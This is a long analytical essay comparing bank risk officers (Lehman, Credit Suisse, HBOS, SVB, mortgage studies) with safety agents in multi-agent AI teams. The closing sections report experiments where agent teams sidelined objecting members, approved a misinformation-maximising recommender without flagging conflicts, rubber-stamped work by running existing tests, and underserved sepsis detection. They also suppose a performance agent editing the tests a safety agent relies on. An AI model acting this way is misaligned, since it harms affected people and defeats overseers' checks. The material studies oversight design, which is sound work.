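Lehman's directors could have checked management, but they received a favourable version of the figures. The table compares what they heard at three meetings in 2007 with the daily figure around the date of each meeting, in billions of dollars.

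| Meeting | Limit | Daily figure | What the directors heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 19 | 3.3 | Almost 3.3, without Archstone | Average of 2.6 for the quarter |
| September 11 | 3.5 | About 3.6 | Risk remained within the limit |
| October 15 | 3.5 | 4.27 | Average of 3.7 for the previous month |

The averages were correct, but each made the bank look safer than it was at the time. The directors first learned of a breach at a meeting in October, more than four months after the Archstone agreement. For that meeting, the chief financial officer, Christopher O'Meara, had the limit removed from the chart that normally showed it next to the risk figure. O'Meara told Valukas that the breach did not trouble management and that it seemed better to explain it in person.

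By then, Lehman had announced that O'Meara, who had been comfortable with the breach, would replace Antoncic as head of risk in December. Valukas found no evidence that the change was connected to the dispute over limits.

Better information might not have changed the board's decisions. Several directors said they would have wanted to discuss the breaches with management, but none said that knowing about them would have changed their views.

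### Known breaches at Credit Suisse

Lehman's executives knowingly exceeded the limits, but senior managers at the Swiss bank Credit Suisse do not seem to have made any such choice. The bank lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when a client, Archegos Capital Management, which managed the fortune of the investor Bill Hwang, could not pay what it owed. Credit Suisse (2021) published an investigation by the law firm Paul, Weiss, which interviewed more than 80 people for a committee of the bank's board.

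According to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos*, the investigators found that Credit Suisse's systems had identified the risks but that the unit serving hedge funds had "systematically ignored" them. Days before Archegos collapsed, the bank returned $2.4 billion of the collateral that protected it against a default.

Investigators of Credit Suisse's Archegos disaster blamed supervisors in both the investment bank and the risk function for failing to control breaches of limits, according to Moharkan (2021), *What does Credit Suisse investigation into Archegos fiasco reveal?* According to Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster*, the risk department was not tough enough, and the business feared losing the client more than it feared the risks the client brought. Because of this fear, deadlock worked against anyone who wanted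 to demand more collateral. As with a delayed software release, the lost fees would have been easier to see than the harm prevented.

Responsibility was also unclear, because the business had two heads and each believed the other was running it. This resembles diffusion of responsibility, in which people do less about a problem because they think it is someone else's. The problem also did not reach anyone who could settle it. Hetzner (2021), in *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss*, writes that senior management did not know how much the bank had at stake with Archegos until the collapse.

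Staff on both sides had access to the warnings, so a low referral share does not explain this case. The weakness came afterwards, when a person had to turn a computer system's warning into an objection and take it to someone with more authority. Staff can tolerate a breach without anyone making a decision or answering for it, whereas an override requires a senior manager to do both. The bank removed nine executives and punished 23 people in all, but only after it had lost the money.

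### Missing challenge at HBOS

HBOS, a large British bank that had not taken up complicated investment banking, ran short of cash in the same crisis as Lehman. It asked the Bank of England for emergency funding on October 1, 2008, according to *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), a report by Britain's two main financial regulators, the FCA and PRA. At the Bank of England's *HBOS Report Press Conference* (2015), the regulators called HBOS a simple bank that had managed its risks poorly, both in the loans it made and in how it funded them.

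The regulators mainly criticised HBOS's governance for a lack of challenge. Comsure's *UK regulators report on the failure of HBOS Group* says they found that executives expanded the bank rapidly and that neither the board nor the control functions, the units that check the business, challenged them. A summary by Advance HE adds that no outside director had experience of corporate banking and that the board had never decided how much risk it was willing to take.

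That last omission would have made it harder to object. Antoncic could at least show that Lehman was above its limit. A risk officer without an agreed limit has to argue each case anew against executives who can point to years of profitable growth. The economy had been growing almost without interruption for a long time, so the evidence available then would have favoured the executives.

HBOS is therefore mainly an example of control functions rarely objecting to the business. A manager who looked only for conflicts between the two would have found little wrong.

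### An empty post at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, had no working chief risk officer for about eight months of the year before it failed in March 2023. Insurance Journal's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023) reports that Laura Izurieta stopped performing the role in April 2022 and left the company in October. Kim Olson took over in December, about three months before the failure, and worked from New York while most of the other top executives were on the West Coast.

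Other risk staff presumably kept working during the gap, but the most serious decisions need someone senior enough to argue with the chief executive, and the bank had nobody in that position. So the referral share fell for the decisions that matter most, without the bank having to overrule anyone.

The gap was more dangerous because interest rates had begun to rise. Higher rates reduce the value of the long-term bonds a bank already owns, but this is less of a problem if depositors leave their money in place, since the bank can then hold the bonds until they are repaid. A bank's estimate of its risk therefore depends heavily on what it assumes about its depositors. In April 2022, the month Izurieta stopped working as risk officer, the bank hired a consultant whose report judged its deposits to be safer, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*.

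Changing an assumption like this can have the same effect as raising a limit. Lehman's managers did both in the same year, setting a higher limit and recalculating it. A new assumption is harder to notice, because the limit stays where it was and the measured risk falls beneath it. The assumption may also be correct, which makes it difficult to contest. A performance agent could do the equivalent by editing the tests or risk scores the safety agent relies on. The safety agent would then object less often, even though the work was just as dangerous.

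Supervisors outside the bank did object to its conduct. The Federal Reserve (2023), the American central bank, reviewed its own supervision and found that its staff had been slow to see how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it correct the weaknesses they identified. The supervisors had legal powers that no chief risk officer has. In Dahl's terms, they had a strong base of power but left much of it unused.

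### Firms that acted on warnings

Some firms used their risk information well in the same markets that ruined Lehman. In late 2007, regulators from five countries compared how large financial firms were coping with the first months of the crisis, and published their findings as the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). According to the Hedge Fund Law Report's *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Observations on Risk Management Practices*, firms that did better shared information more widely across the organisation, valued their own assets more rigorously, and had more informative and responsive risk management. Leveraged lending, the business in which Lehman stopped enforcing its cap, was one of three areas where differences in practice mattered most.

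These firms faced similar competition and opportunities for profit, which suggests that pressure to take risks does not always override warnings against them. The regulators' findings also suggest that risk staff can influence decisions without relying on formal authority. If business managers see and trust the same risk figures as the risk staff, some will reduce their risks without anyone having to object. Like the effect of an unused veto, this influence would not appear in a count of objections.

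*How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) supports this idea. It compared risk managers at two banks and found that influence came from building tools that the business units used in their own work. Nagioff's meeting with Fuld fits this pattern, since a loss estimate prepared for the decision at hand had an effect that months of general concern had not. But a risk manager who needs business units to adopt a tool has a reason to design one they will like, which could become a step towards capture by those units.

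The regulators' comparison is only modest evidence. The CFO's *Stress test* points out that it covered just 11 of the largest firms and came with many caveats. The regulators published it in March 2008, six months before Lehman failed, so they were judging how firms had handled only the start of the crisis. The firms that lost less may also have been lucky in what they owned, which would have made their risk management look better.

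### How far the inquiries can be trusted

These cases come from inquiries held after disasters, so they cannot show how often companies sideline their risk staff or how much doing so contributes to failure. Suppose that eight in ten banks overrule their risk officers during a boom. Inquiries would then find overruled risk officers at about eight in ten failed banks, even if overruling them made no difference. To tell whether it did, researchers would also need to examine the banks that overruled their risk officers and survived.

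Hindsight is a second problem, because some of the most damning statements about Lehman date from its final weeks. On September 1, 2008, one employee wrote that the risk function had lacked sufficient authority, and on September 15, the day of the bankruptcy, another accused management of gambling recklessly. Antoncic wrote in April 2008 that everyone had seen "the train wreck coming", but by then Bear Stearns, a rival bank, had nearly collapsed.

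In early 2007, it was also reasonable to favor expanding. Lehman's executives believed that the trouble in subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) would not spread to the rest of the economy, and some government officials agreed. Lehman had also profited from expanding during earlier downturns while its competitors held back. Someone who had warned against each of those expansions would have been wrong several times before being right in 2007, and no inquiry would have recorded the earlier warnings.

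Interviews have a related weakness, because people who worked at a failed bank have good reason to remember that they objected, and their superiors have good reason to remember that nobody did. Valukas's conclusions also concern legal liability. He found that Lehman's managers regularly disregarded or overruled the bank's controls, but he found no grounds for a claim against them over their handling of risk, because the limits were internal policies that management was free to exceed and the law gives executives wide latitude in business decisions.

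The best evidence is what people wrote before they knew the outcome. Antoncic's emails about the firm-wide limit date from November 2006. In April 2007, Kirk warned Gelband that Lehman's risk from its loan commitments had tripled from its previous high. The daily risk figures and the charts for the board are also dated. These records show that Lehman's managers knew about the objections and the breaches and went ahead anyway. The evidence for the other three banks relies more on investigators' later judgments, especially that control staff at HBOS and Credit Suisse should have pushed harder.

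This evidence does not show whether Lehman would have survived if its managers had listened. Antoncic was willing to raise the limit by $300 or $400 million, and even within that limit the bank could still have held a great deal of property it could not sell. Estimating the effect of a stronger risk function requires data on both failed and surviving banks, which statistical studies of the industry provide.

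## Which kinds of authority make a risk function effective?

Nearly every large bank has a risk function, but its powers range from a seat at meetings to the final decision on a loan. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, found that mortgage defaults at a European bank fell by more than half where risk managers had the final decision. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, studied American rules requiring large banks to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer, and found no effect on the banks' risk. Economic theory offers some reasons why these results might differ, starting with why a company would set two employees against each other.

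### Why two opposed agents can beat one

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why a company can do better with two employees who have opposite goals than with one who weighs both profit and risk. Suppose a manager will keep the current policy unless someone finds good evidence for expanding it or for cutting it back. Evidence on both sides cancels out, and the policy stays. The manager cannot see how hard anyone searched, so rewards can depend only on the final decision.

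In an invented example, each search costs the investigator 1 and has a 40% chance of finding evidence. A single investigator who searches one side changes the policy 40% of the time. Searching both sides raises this to only 48%, because evidence found on both sides cancels out. The second search adds 8 percentage points, so the reward for a change must be at least 1/0.08 = 12.5 to make it worthwhile. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the second would add nothing, and no reward for changing the policy would be large enough. An investigator who found evidence on both sides would also gain by hiding what they found on one side.

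Now suppose two investigators each search one side and earn a reward only if their own side wins. Each search raises that side's chance of winning by 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percentage points, so a reward of about 4.2 is enough. The company can expect to pay about 2 in total, compared with 6 for the single investigator, and it gets a full search of both sides.

The argument assumes that a neutral party decides, as a judge does after hearing the prosecution and the defence. A safety agent with an approval right is both advocate and judge, so the theory supports a separate safety role more clearly than it supports giving that role the final decision. Adding advocates can also leave the decision-maker worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when presenting evidence is costly, each party may present less because others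 are presenting theirs. A safety agent that had to write a long report for every objection might leave some objections for other agents to raise.

### Authority without information

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects, some of which would turn out very badly. The superior has probability E of learning which projects are good, and the subordinate has probability e.

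A superior who knows the projects picks the best one from the superior's own point of view. A superior who knows nothing does better to accept an informed subordinate's recommendation than to choose blindly. If neither knows anything, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore makes the real decision with probability:

(1 − E) × e

If E is 0.5 and e is 0.8, the subordinate decides 40% of the time. If the superior becomes overloaded and E drops to 0.1, the share rises to 72%, although the superior still has the right to overrule every recommendation. Urgent decisions have a similar effect because they leave less time to investigate. A performance agent could erode a safety agent's influence in this way by producing changes faster than the safety agent can examine them.

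Competition between companies can add to the time pressure. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2016) models financial firms that race one another to trading opportunities. Risk management becomes more costly as the race speeds up, so each firm can have good reason to abandon it, even though the firms would be better off if they all kept it.

The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model defers only if the two sides want fairly similar things. A safety agent that distrusts the performance agent might instead refuse every proposal it doesn't understand. Whether the safety agent defers or refuses, its decision no longer depends on how dangerous the proposal is, and refusing so broadly also gives managers a good reason to override it.

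Formal authority can also reduce the information that reaches its holder. When their goals are far apart, a subordinate may tell a superior less, fearing that a well-informed superior will overrule the subordinate's preferred project. An approval right could therefore make performance agents less open with the safety agent. It would help if the safety agent could inspect the work directly instead of relying on their description of it.

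### When independence fails

*Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a trader who proposes an investment and a risk manager who approves or rejects it. The trader chooses between two assets with the same expected value, one of which has larger possible gains and losses. A public signal indicates which asset is more likely to pay off. The trader leans towards the riskier asset regardless of the signal, because traders share in gains but not in losses.

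The risk manager weighs an investment's chance of success against the cost of the capital it would tie up, and so is less likely to approve an asset that the signal points against. A trader who expects this may propose the better asset from the start. Like the presidential veto, the risk manager's authority has much of its effect by deterring proposals.

Suppose the signal is right 70% of the time, and the risk manager gets the same reward for any successful investment, whatever its size. If all costs of capital between zero and that reward are equally likely, the risk manager approves the asset that the signal favours 70% of the time and the other one 30% of the time. The trader's chance of getting approval and earning a bonus is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% for the favoured asset and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% for the other. The trader will therefore propose the risky asset against the signal only if its bonus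 is more than 5.4 times the other asset's. If the trader did not need approval, the chances would be 70% and 30%, and a bonus 2.3 times the other asset's would be enough.

The table gives this multiple for three levels of signal accuracy. In the last column, the risk manager's reward rises with the investment's gain in the same proportion as the trader's bonus.

| Signal accuracy | No risk manager | Risk manager with a flat reward | Risk manager rewarded like the trader |
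|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 |

Under these assumptions, a risk manager whose rewards resemble the trader's does not change what the trader proposes, although it can reject the proposal. Even an independent risk manager fails if the trader's bonus is too steep, the assets become riskier or the signal becomes less reliable. Developers could create the first problem in an AI safety agent by training or evaluating it on the whole team's success.

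Landier and colleagues also consider side deals, such as a trader helping a lenient risk manager get a better-paid job on the trading side. The larger the gap between what the trader and the risk manager gain from the risky asset, the more likely these deals become. Fixed pay protects the risk manager's judgment, but it widens this gap and so makes side deals more likely. After the French bank Société Générale lost $7.7 billion on trades by Jérôme Kerviel in 2008, its internal inquiry referred to collusion by an employee whose job was to support Kerviel's trading.

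One remedy in the model is to charge the trader more for capital when a proposal goes against the signal. A large enough surcharge always leads the trader to choose the better asset. But a bank that sets the surcharge from market prices will set it too low when the market underestimates risk, which is when traders most need restraining.

### Risk managers with the final decision

The bank that Berg studied paid loan officers according to how much they lent and gave risk managers a fixed salary. When too many loans defaulted, people at the bank blamed risk management, not the loan officers. This arrangement is close to the one in *Advocates*, except that the bank had no neutral judge. The risk manager made the final decision on riskier applications. An implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications kept risk managers from refusing too many, and they accepted about 80%.

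The bank's computer system, not the loan officers or risk managers, determined which applications the risk managers saw. The loan officer entered details of the borrower and the property, and the system calculated a credit rating, from 1 (best) to 12 (worst), and the size of the loan as a percentage of the property's value. Loan officers could approve an application on their own if the combination of these two figures was safe enough. The system sent riskier applications to a risk manager and rejected the riskiest, which made up less than 1% of the total.

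The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to borrowers, but they received copies of all the documents and could question the loan officer. In one case, a risk manager rejected a loan for an old house that clearly needed refurbishing, because the application left out the refurbishment cost, which the buyers could not have afforded. A loan officer paid by volume had a reason to overlook that cost.

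Berg had data on 76,372 loan applications from February 2008 to September 2011. Of the loans that needed risk managers' approval, 3.18% defaulted within two years, compared with 2.81% of the others. The loans they reviewed were riskier to begin with, so the higher default rate doesn't show that the risk managers were ineffective.

A fairer comparison is between applications just on either side of the cutoff for risk-manager approval. From May 2009, if a loan was for 90% to 100% of the property's value, a borrower rated 6 needed a risk manager's approval and a borrower rated 5 did not. The default rate was 4.36% at rating 5 and 2.54% at rating 6, even though borrowers rated 6 are slightly riskier. After allowing for the trend on each side of the cutoff, Berg estimated that the risk managers reduced the odds of default by 66%, or about 2.8 percentage points. Before May 2009, when the cutoff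 did not exist, there was no such drop between the two ratings.

Until May 2009, risk managers had reviewed only loans for more than the property's value. The bank then extended their review to loans of 90% to 100% of the value with ratings of 6 to 8, and loans of 72% to 90% with a rating of 8. Defaults fell across the bank after this rule change, but the odds of default fell almost 60% further for newly reviewed loans than for other loans. Default rates in both groups had been roughly flat before the change, and the extra fall came suddenly in May 2009, so a gradual economic recovery is an unlikely explanation.

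Loan officers could have distorted these comparisons by changing applications to avoid a review. If they did this mainly for their riskiest customers, they would have raised the default rate among unreviewed loans, making the risk managers look effective even if they had achieved nothing. The system kept every version of the figures that a loan officer entered, so Berg re-estimated the effect based on whether the first version of each application required a review, regardless of whether it got one. The estimate shrank only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, so loan officers may have steered some risky loans around the risk managers, but this explains little of the result.

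Brown and colleagues (2013), cited by Berg, found that loan officers elsewhere responded to risk controls in a way that is harder to detect, by inflating their subjective assessments of borrowers. A safety agent that relies on other agents' descriptions of their work could be misled in the same way. An unalterable record of earlier versions, like the one at this bank, would at least let someone check.

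The risk managers must also have been good at choosing what to reject, since rejecting loans at random would not change the default rate among the rest. Suppose 5% of a group of loans would default, and risk managers halve this by rejecting one loan in five. Then 15% of the rejected loans would have defaulted. Berg gives the same figure, equivalent to 7.5% a year, and notes that the bank's average margin was only about 1%. Most of the rejected loans would probably have lost the bank money.

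The risk managers had little influence as measured by the three factors. They saw 11% of applications, rejected about 20% of those, and always prevailed, so they changed about 2% of all decisions. Their effect on the reviewed loans was still large because the system sent them the applications where a second opinion mattered most. But a safety agent can be very effective on the cases it reviews and still miss most of the harm. Berg's totals imply that about 820 of the bank's roughly 900 defaults were on loans that needed no approval from a risk manager.

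Berg attributes the result to the opposed incentives of loan officers and risk managers, and tests two other explanations. The effect did not depend on the loan officer's experience, but if risk managers helped because they had more experience, it should have been largest when the loan officer had little. Risk managers also made no more difference to long-standing customers' loans than to others, which counts against the explanation that loan officers were going easy on those customers.

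### Requiring a committee or a chief risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act, which the US passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board committee on risk. Rules under the act also required banks with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer. Many banks already had both, so Balasubramanyan and colleagues could compare banks that had to make a change with similar banks that did not. They had data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

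Risk fell at both groups of banks after the law passed, but it fell no further at those that had to add a committee. A comparison of banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold also showed no effect.

Banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer became riskier relative to banks that already had one, by about 23% of the median level of risk. This probably does not mean that chief risk officers are harmful. Risk had risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had one, so it had further to fall afterwards. The difference was also no longer statistically significant when Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009.

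The samples were also so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Only 14 of the 94 banks had to add a committee, and only 4 had to appoint a chief risk officer. A benefit would be especially hard to detect in share prices, which respond to much more than a bank's own decisions. The study is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against any effect at all. The changes it examined were also mandatory, and a bank that chose to appoint a chief risk officer might give that person more support.

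Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest two reasons why the requirements might have done little. Banks may have created the positions without giving them any power. Or they may have examined their risks more closely, which led some to take less risk and others more.

### Rank, pay and access to the board

If a title is not enough, the standing of the person who holds it may still matter. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, combined six facts about a bank into an index of the strength of its risk function:

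- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They applied the index to 72 large American banks and compared it with each bank's "tail risk" in the following year, meaning the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of days. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the method. The larger figure comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, and is equivalent to a fall of about 4.1% instead of 4.7%. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis also had fewer bad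 loans and higher profits during it.

By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer or an equivalent, so the title cannot explain the differences between banks at the end of this period. Only 43.5% had one among their five highest-paid executives in 2009. Keys and colleagues (2009), whose work Ellul and Yerramilli cite, found that mortgages had lower default rates at lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay.

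However, high pay may be a sign of influence rather than its cause. A cautious bank tends to avoid large risks and to value its risk officer. As some evidence of this, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with the heaviest losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in the following years, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Further tests suggest that changes in a bank's appetite for risk cannot explain the whole relationship, but Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to separate. Giving a safety agent a grander title in an organisation that does not care about safety might therefore achieve little.

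Who the risk officer reports to may also matter. According to Balasubramanyan and colleagues, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that bank shares performed better in 2007 and 2008 if the chief risk officer reported to the board, while having a risk committee made no difference. A risk officer who reports to the chief executive has to raise objections with someone who may have approved the strategy. But share prices from two crisis years are only indirect evidence, since cautious boards may be more likely to want the risk officer to report to them. Banks also disclose little about these arrangements. In an earlier version of their paper, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) recorded whether each bank's main committee of risk managers reported to the board, but left this out of their index partly because the information was missing in over a quarter of cases.

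A chief risk officer may even make a bank less careful. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied banks between 1995 and 2010 and found that those that hired one went on to use risky derivatives more (derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). According to Balasubramanyan and colleagues, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin attribute this to moral licensing, in which people feel freer to take risks after doing something responsible. Managers may also feel that risk has become somebody else's job, an effect known as diffusion of responsibility. Or banks may have hired risk officers because they were already planning to trade more derivatives. If the licensing explanation is right, a safety agent could have negative influence, making the rest of the team less careful than it would be without one.

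### Power over decisions

One way to reconcile these findings is that risk staff are effective when they have power over individual decisions and have little effect without it. At the bank Berg studied, a rule determined which loans the risk managers reviewed, and those loans needed their consent. The American rules required banks to appoint certain people and hold certain meetings, but did not give chief risk officers the right to stop individual transactions. Lehman Brothers also had a chief risk officer, but its executives overruled her on the size of individual loans.

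This reading also fits the theories. The risk managers at the European bank had the documents they needed and a limited number of cases, so they were less likely to become the rubber stamp that Aghion and Tirole describe. Their pay did not rise with lending, which avoided one of the main problems in the model by Landier and colleagues. Legislators can require banks to have a chief risk officer more easily than they can create these conditions.

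But the studies differ in too many other ways to establish the point. Berg measured defaults on individual loans, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured the volatility of whole banks. A chief risk officer who improved mortgage lending as much as those risk managers did might not visibly change the share price. The mortgage study also covers only one bank, whose management had just decided to tighten lending. Its risk managers had their superiors' support when they overruled loan officers, which is much easier than opposing the superiors themselves.

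Mortgages also suit a risk function unusually well. The bank could measure most of the risk in advance with a credit rating. Defaults were common enough for risk managers to learn what a bad loan looks like, and Berg could count them within two years. A safety agent that guards against rare or unfamiliar harms has no comparable record to learn from. Even with complete authority, it may reject the wrong things, and nobody would find out for a long time.

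The implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications could become a weakness too. It stopped risk managers from blocking too much, but if a much larger share of applications had been bad, it would have pressured them to approve some of the bad ones. If the bank raised the share it expected them to accept whenever lending was slow, the risk managers' influence would erode, as the safety agent's did in the bargaining example.

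It is also unclear how much of the fall in defaults came from giving risk managers the final decision, because they decided applications on one side of the line and had no role in those on the other. Defaults may have fallen partly because a second person with different incentives read the application, and loan officers might have followed good advice even if they had been free to ignore it. To separate the two effects, a bank would have to let the same risk managers decide on some applications and only advise on others, assigned at random.

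## Do teams of AI agents heed the one responsible for safety?

Researchers can give the same AI agents different powers at random and repeat the task dozens of times, which a bank could hardly do with its risk managers. Srinivasan and colleagues did this with several safety roles. Teams produced the safest work when they had a written safety specification and one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole product and could change any file. Reviewers helped much less, and so did a manager that relied on others to report problems. The experiment built on work by Shen and colleagues, who compared teams to single agents and found that teams often ignored members that objected.

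### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

Shen and colleagues gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams that ran on the same model. In ten, the agents worked as a consultancy for a client whose request invited harmful conduct. Each request resembled a case in which a US federal agency had penalised a company. The other two were software tasks involving the sepsis program and a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation. The consultancy teams consisted of managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another, and a communications director who wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate their discussion before answering.

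In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. Its most profitable customers, who often came from poorer households and minority communities, refinanced their loans repeatedly and paid late fees. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target them and proposed fairer loans and financial education. A team of agents on the same model proposed finding these customers by zip code and sending them automatic offers to refinance. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this task, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

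Language models graded the ethics of each proposal from 1 to 7, using criteria adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents running on Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals received very high scores. But when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

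The language models that graded the proposals might also have given higher scores for cautious wording. To check this, Shen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. The crowdworkers did not know which proposals came from teams. They gave teams 0.38 and single agents 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the language models gave them 0.42 and 0.85. The human ratings support the finding but suggest a somewhat smaller gap. Only one person rated each proposal.

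The gap depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar gap, but with Claude Opus 4.5 it almost disappeared in two of the three settings. The teams' shortfall in ethics fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.142 on the news task. The GPT models showed little or no gap, but this does not mean their teams were safe, because GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics when it worked alone, and teams running on GPT-5-mini often failed to send their emails in the right format.

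### What happened to the agents who objected

The transcripts show how a team could produce a proposal that some of its members opposed. Managers divided each request into parts. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns by email. Agents with narrow roles, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, worked on their own parts, ignored those emails, and later stopped emailing the objectors. The communications director then had to write the proposal mainly from what the remaining agents sent.

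The objectors kept their roles and nobody overruled them, but their referral share, one of the three factors, fell because they had objected. The default also worked against them, because a team can carry on without a member who refuses, while no proposal exists if an agent working alone refuses. Shen and colleagues identified this pattern by reading transcripts and did not count cases, so it is unclear how common it was.

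Some objections changed the proposal, though not necessarily for the better. In the loan task, the agents' concerns led the team to add a plan to document the business reasons for its targeting, which would help the bank defend itself to regulators. Other teams added ethical caveats to a harmful recommendation but kept the recommendation. Counting every change as a successful objection would overstate the objectors' influence.

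In the software teams, the problem was that agents deferred to each other. One coder working on the news recommender devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second coder to approve it. The second coder had written a more balanced method, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it was consistent with their own work.

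Some of these failures may have been mistakes. In one team, an agent wrote documentation that described the goal of limiting misinformation, but a different agent wrote code that put the articles most likely to be false at the top. Of the 50 articles the program recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent on the same task. Neither agent had seen the other's work, but a test of the finished program would have exposed the contradiction.

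Shen and colleagues also assembled 90 consultancies at random, varying their structure, size and instructions. Instructions mattered more than structure, which made little difference. Adding even a few agents whose prompts told them to ignore ethics lowered a team's ethics score without a proportional gain in its business score. The teams with the best combinations of the two scores all had uniform instructions, so for every mixed team, a uniform one did at least as well on both. This does not necessarily contradict the argument that two opposed agents can beat one, because that argument assumed a neutral judge and these consultancies did not have one.

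### Seven ways to make a team safer

Srinivasan and colleagues looked for changes that would make a team as safe as a single agent. They used the sepsis task, in which no program can meet both the safety goal and the budget, so each team has to decide which to favour. The safety score is the percentage of sepsis cases that the program catches.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried seven main changes to their standard team of a manager and eight coders:

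- **Group chat:** all nine agents could discuss the work in a shared channel.
- **Review:** a reviewer had to approve each subtask. The reviewer was a separate agent, another coder or the manager.
- **Safety review:** the same reviewers also had to consider how each piece of work affected the safety of the whole system.
- **Shared responsibility:** every coder was personally responsible for the system's safety and had to fix any problem it saw, in any file.
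- **Escalation:** coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, who decided what to do.
- **Safety document:** the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work.
- **Safety lead:** one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file.

Only the document and the lead together reliably brought teams up to the level of a single agent. The lead alone was the next most reliable, while the document and the group chat helped some models. Neither kind of review closed the gap, nor did shared responsibility or escalation.

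The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the standard team's safety score. The single-agent column shows how many points the remedies had to add for the team to match a single agent.

| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 54 | 54 | 79 | 84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 16 | 16 | 23 | 29 |
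| Opus 4.6 | 35 | −3 | 7 | 38 | 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 19 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 6 | 11 | −1 | 11 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had by far the largest gap. The document and the lead together added 84 points, so its standard team could have caught at most 16% of sepsis cases. A perfectly accurate program could catch half of them without exceeding the budget. No real program would be that accurate, but a score this low looks more like neglect than a decision to save money.

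The three most capable models in the later experiment had large gaps on the same task as Opus 4.5, whose earlier result had raised the hope that better training of individual models would solve the problem. The comparison is not exact, because coders in the earlier teams had to approve one another's work, but a designer still cannot assume that a more capable model will make a safer team.

Some teams with a safety lead caught more sepsis cases than a single agent did, but catching more cases usually means treating more people who do not have sepsis. To allow for this, Srinivasan and colleagues also tested a single agent whose prompt stressed its responsibility for safety. They wanted the teams' results to fall between those of that agent and the ordinary single agent, and the combined remedy put teams near the top of that range.

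### Why the lead succeeded where others failed

The lead may have succeeded because it had both sole responsibility and the power to act. The risk managers in Berg's bank study also had both, since they had to decide every application that the computer system sent them. Two of the failed remedies each lacked one of the two. Under shared responsibility, every coder could repair any file, but each could leave the job to somebody else. Under escalation, the manager alone was responsible, but it could not edit files and depended on the coders to report problems. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the prompts also differed in other ways.

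Reviewers had a different problem because they approved subtasks rather than the finished program. A component can meet its specification and still contribute to a program that sends sick patients home. Telling reviewers to consider the whole system may not help much if they review a component before the others exist.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility. To measure it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Averaged across the models, an agent in the standard team discovered the harm in only 27% of runs. Agents that discovered it sometimes named a colleague who should deal with it, or argued that it did not need fixing.

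A mediation analysis then estimated how much of each remedy's benefit ran through these three steps. Averaged over the five models, a lead added 26.4 points to the safety score. Among runs that were alike in whether anyone had tested the program, the lead's advantage was 19.7 points. It was 18.2 points among runs that were also alike in whether anyone had discovered the harm, and 6.4 points among those that were also alike in whether anyone had tried to fix it. The share of the lead's gain that the three steps account for is therefore:

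(26.4 − 6.4)/26.4 = 76%

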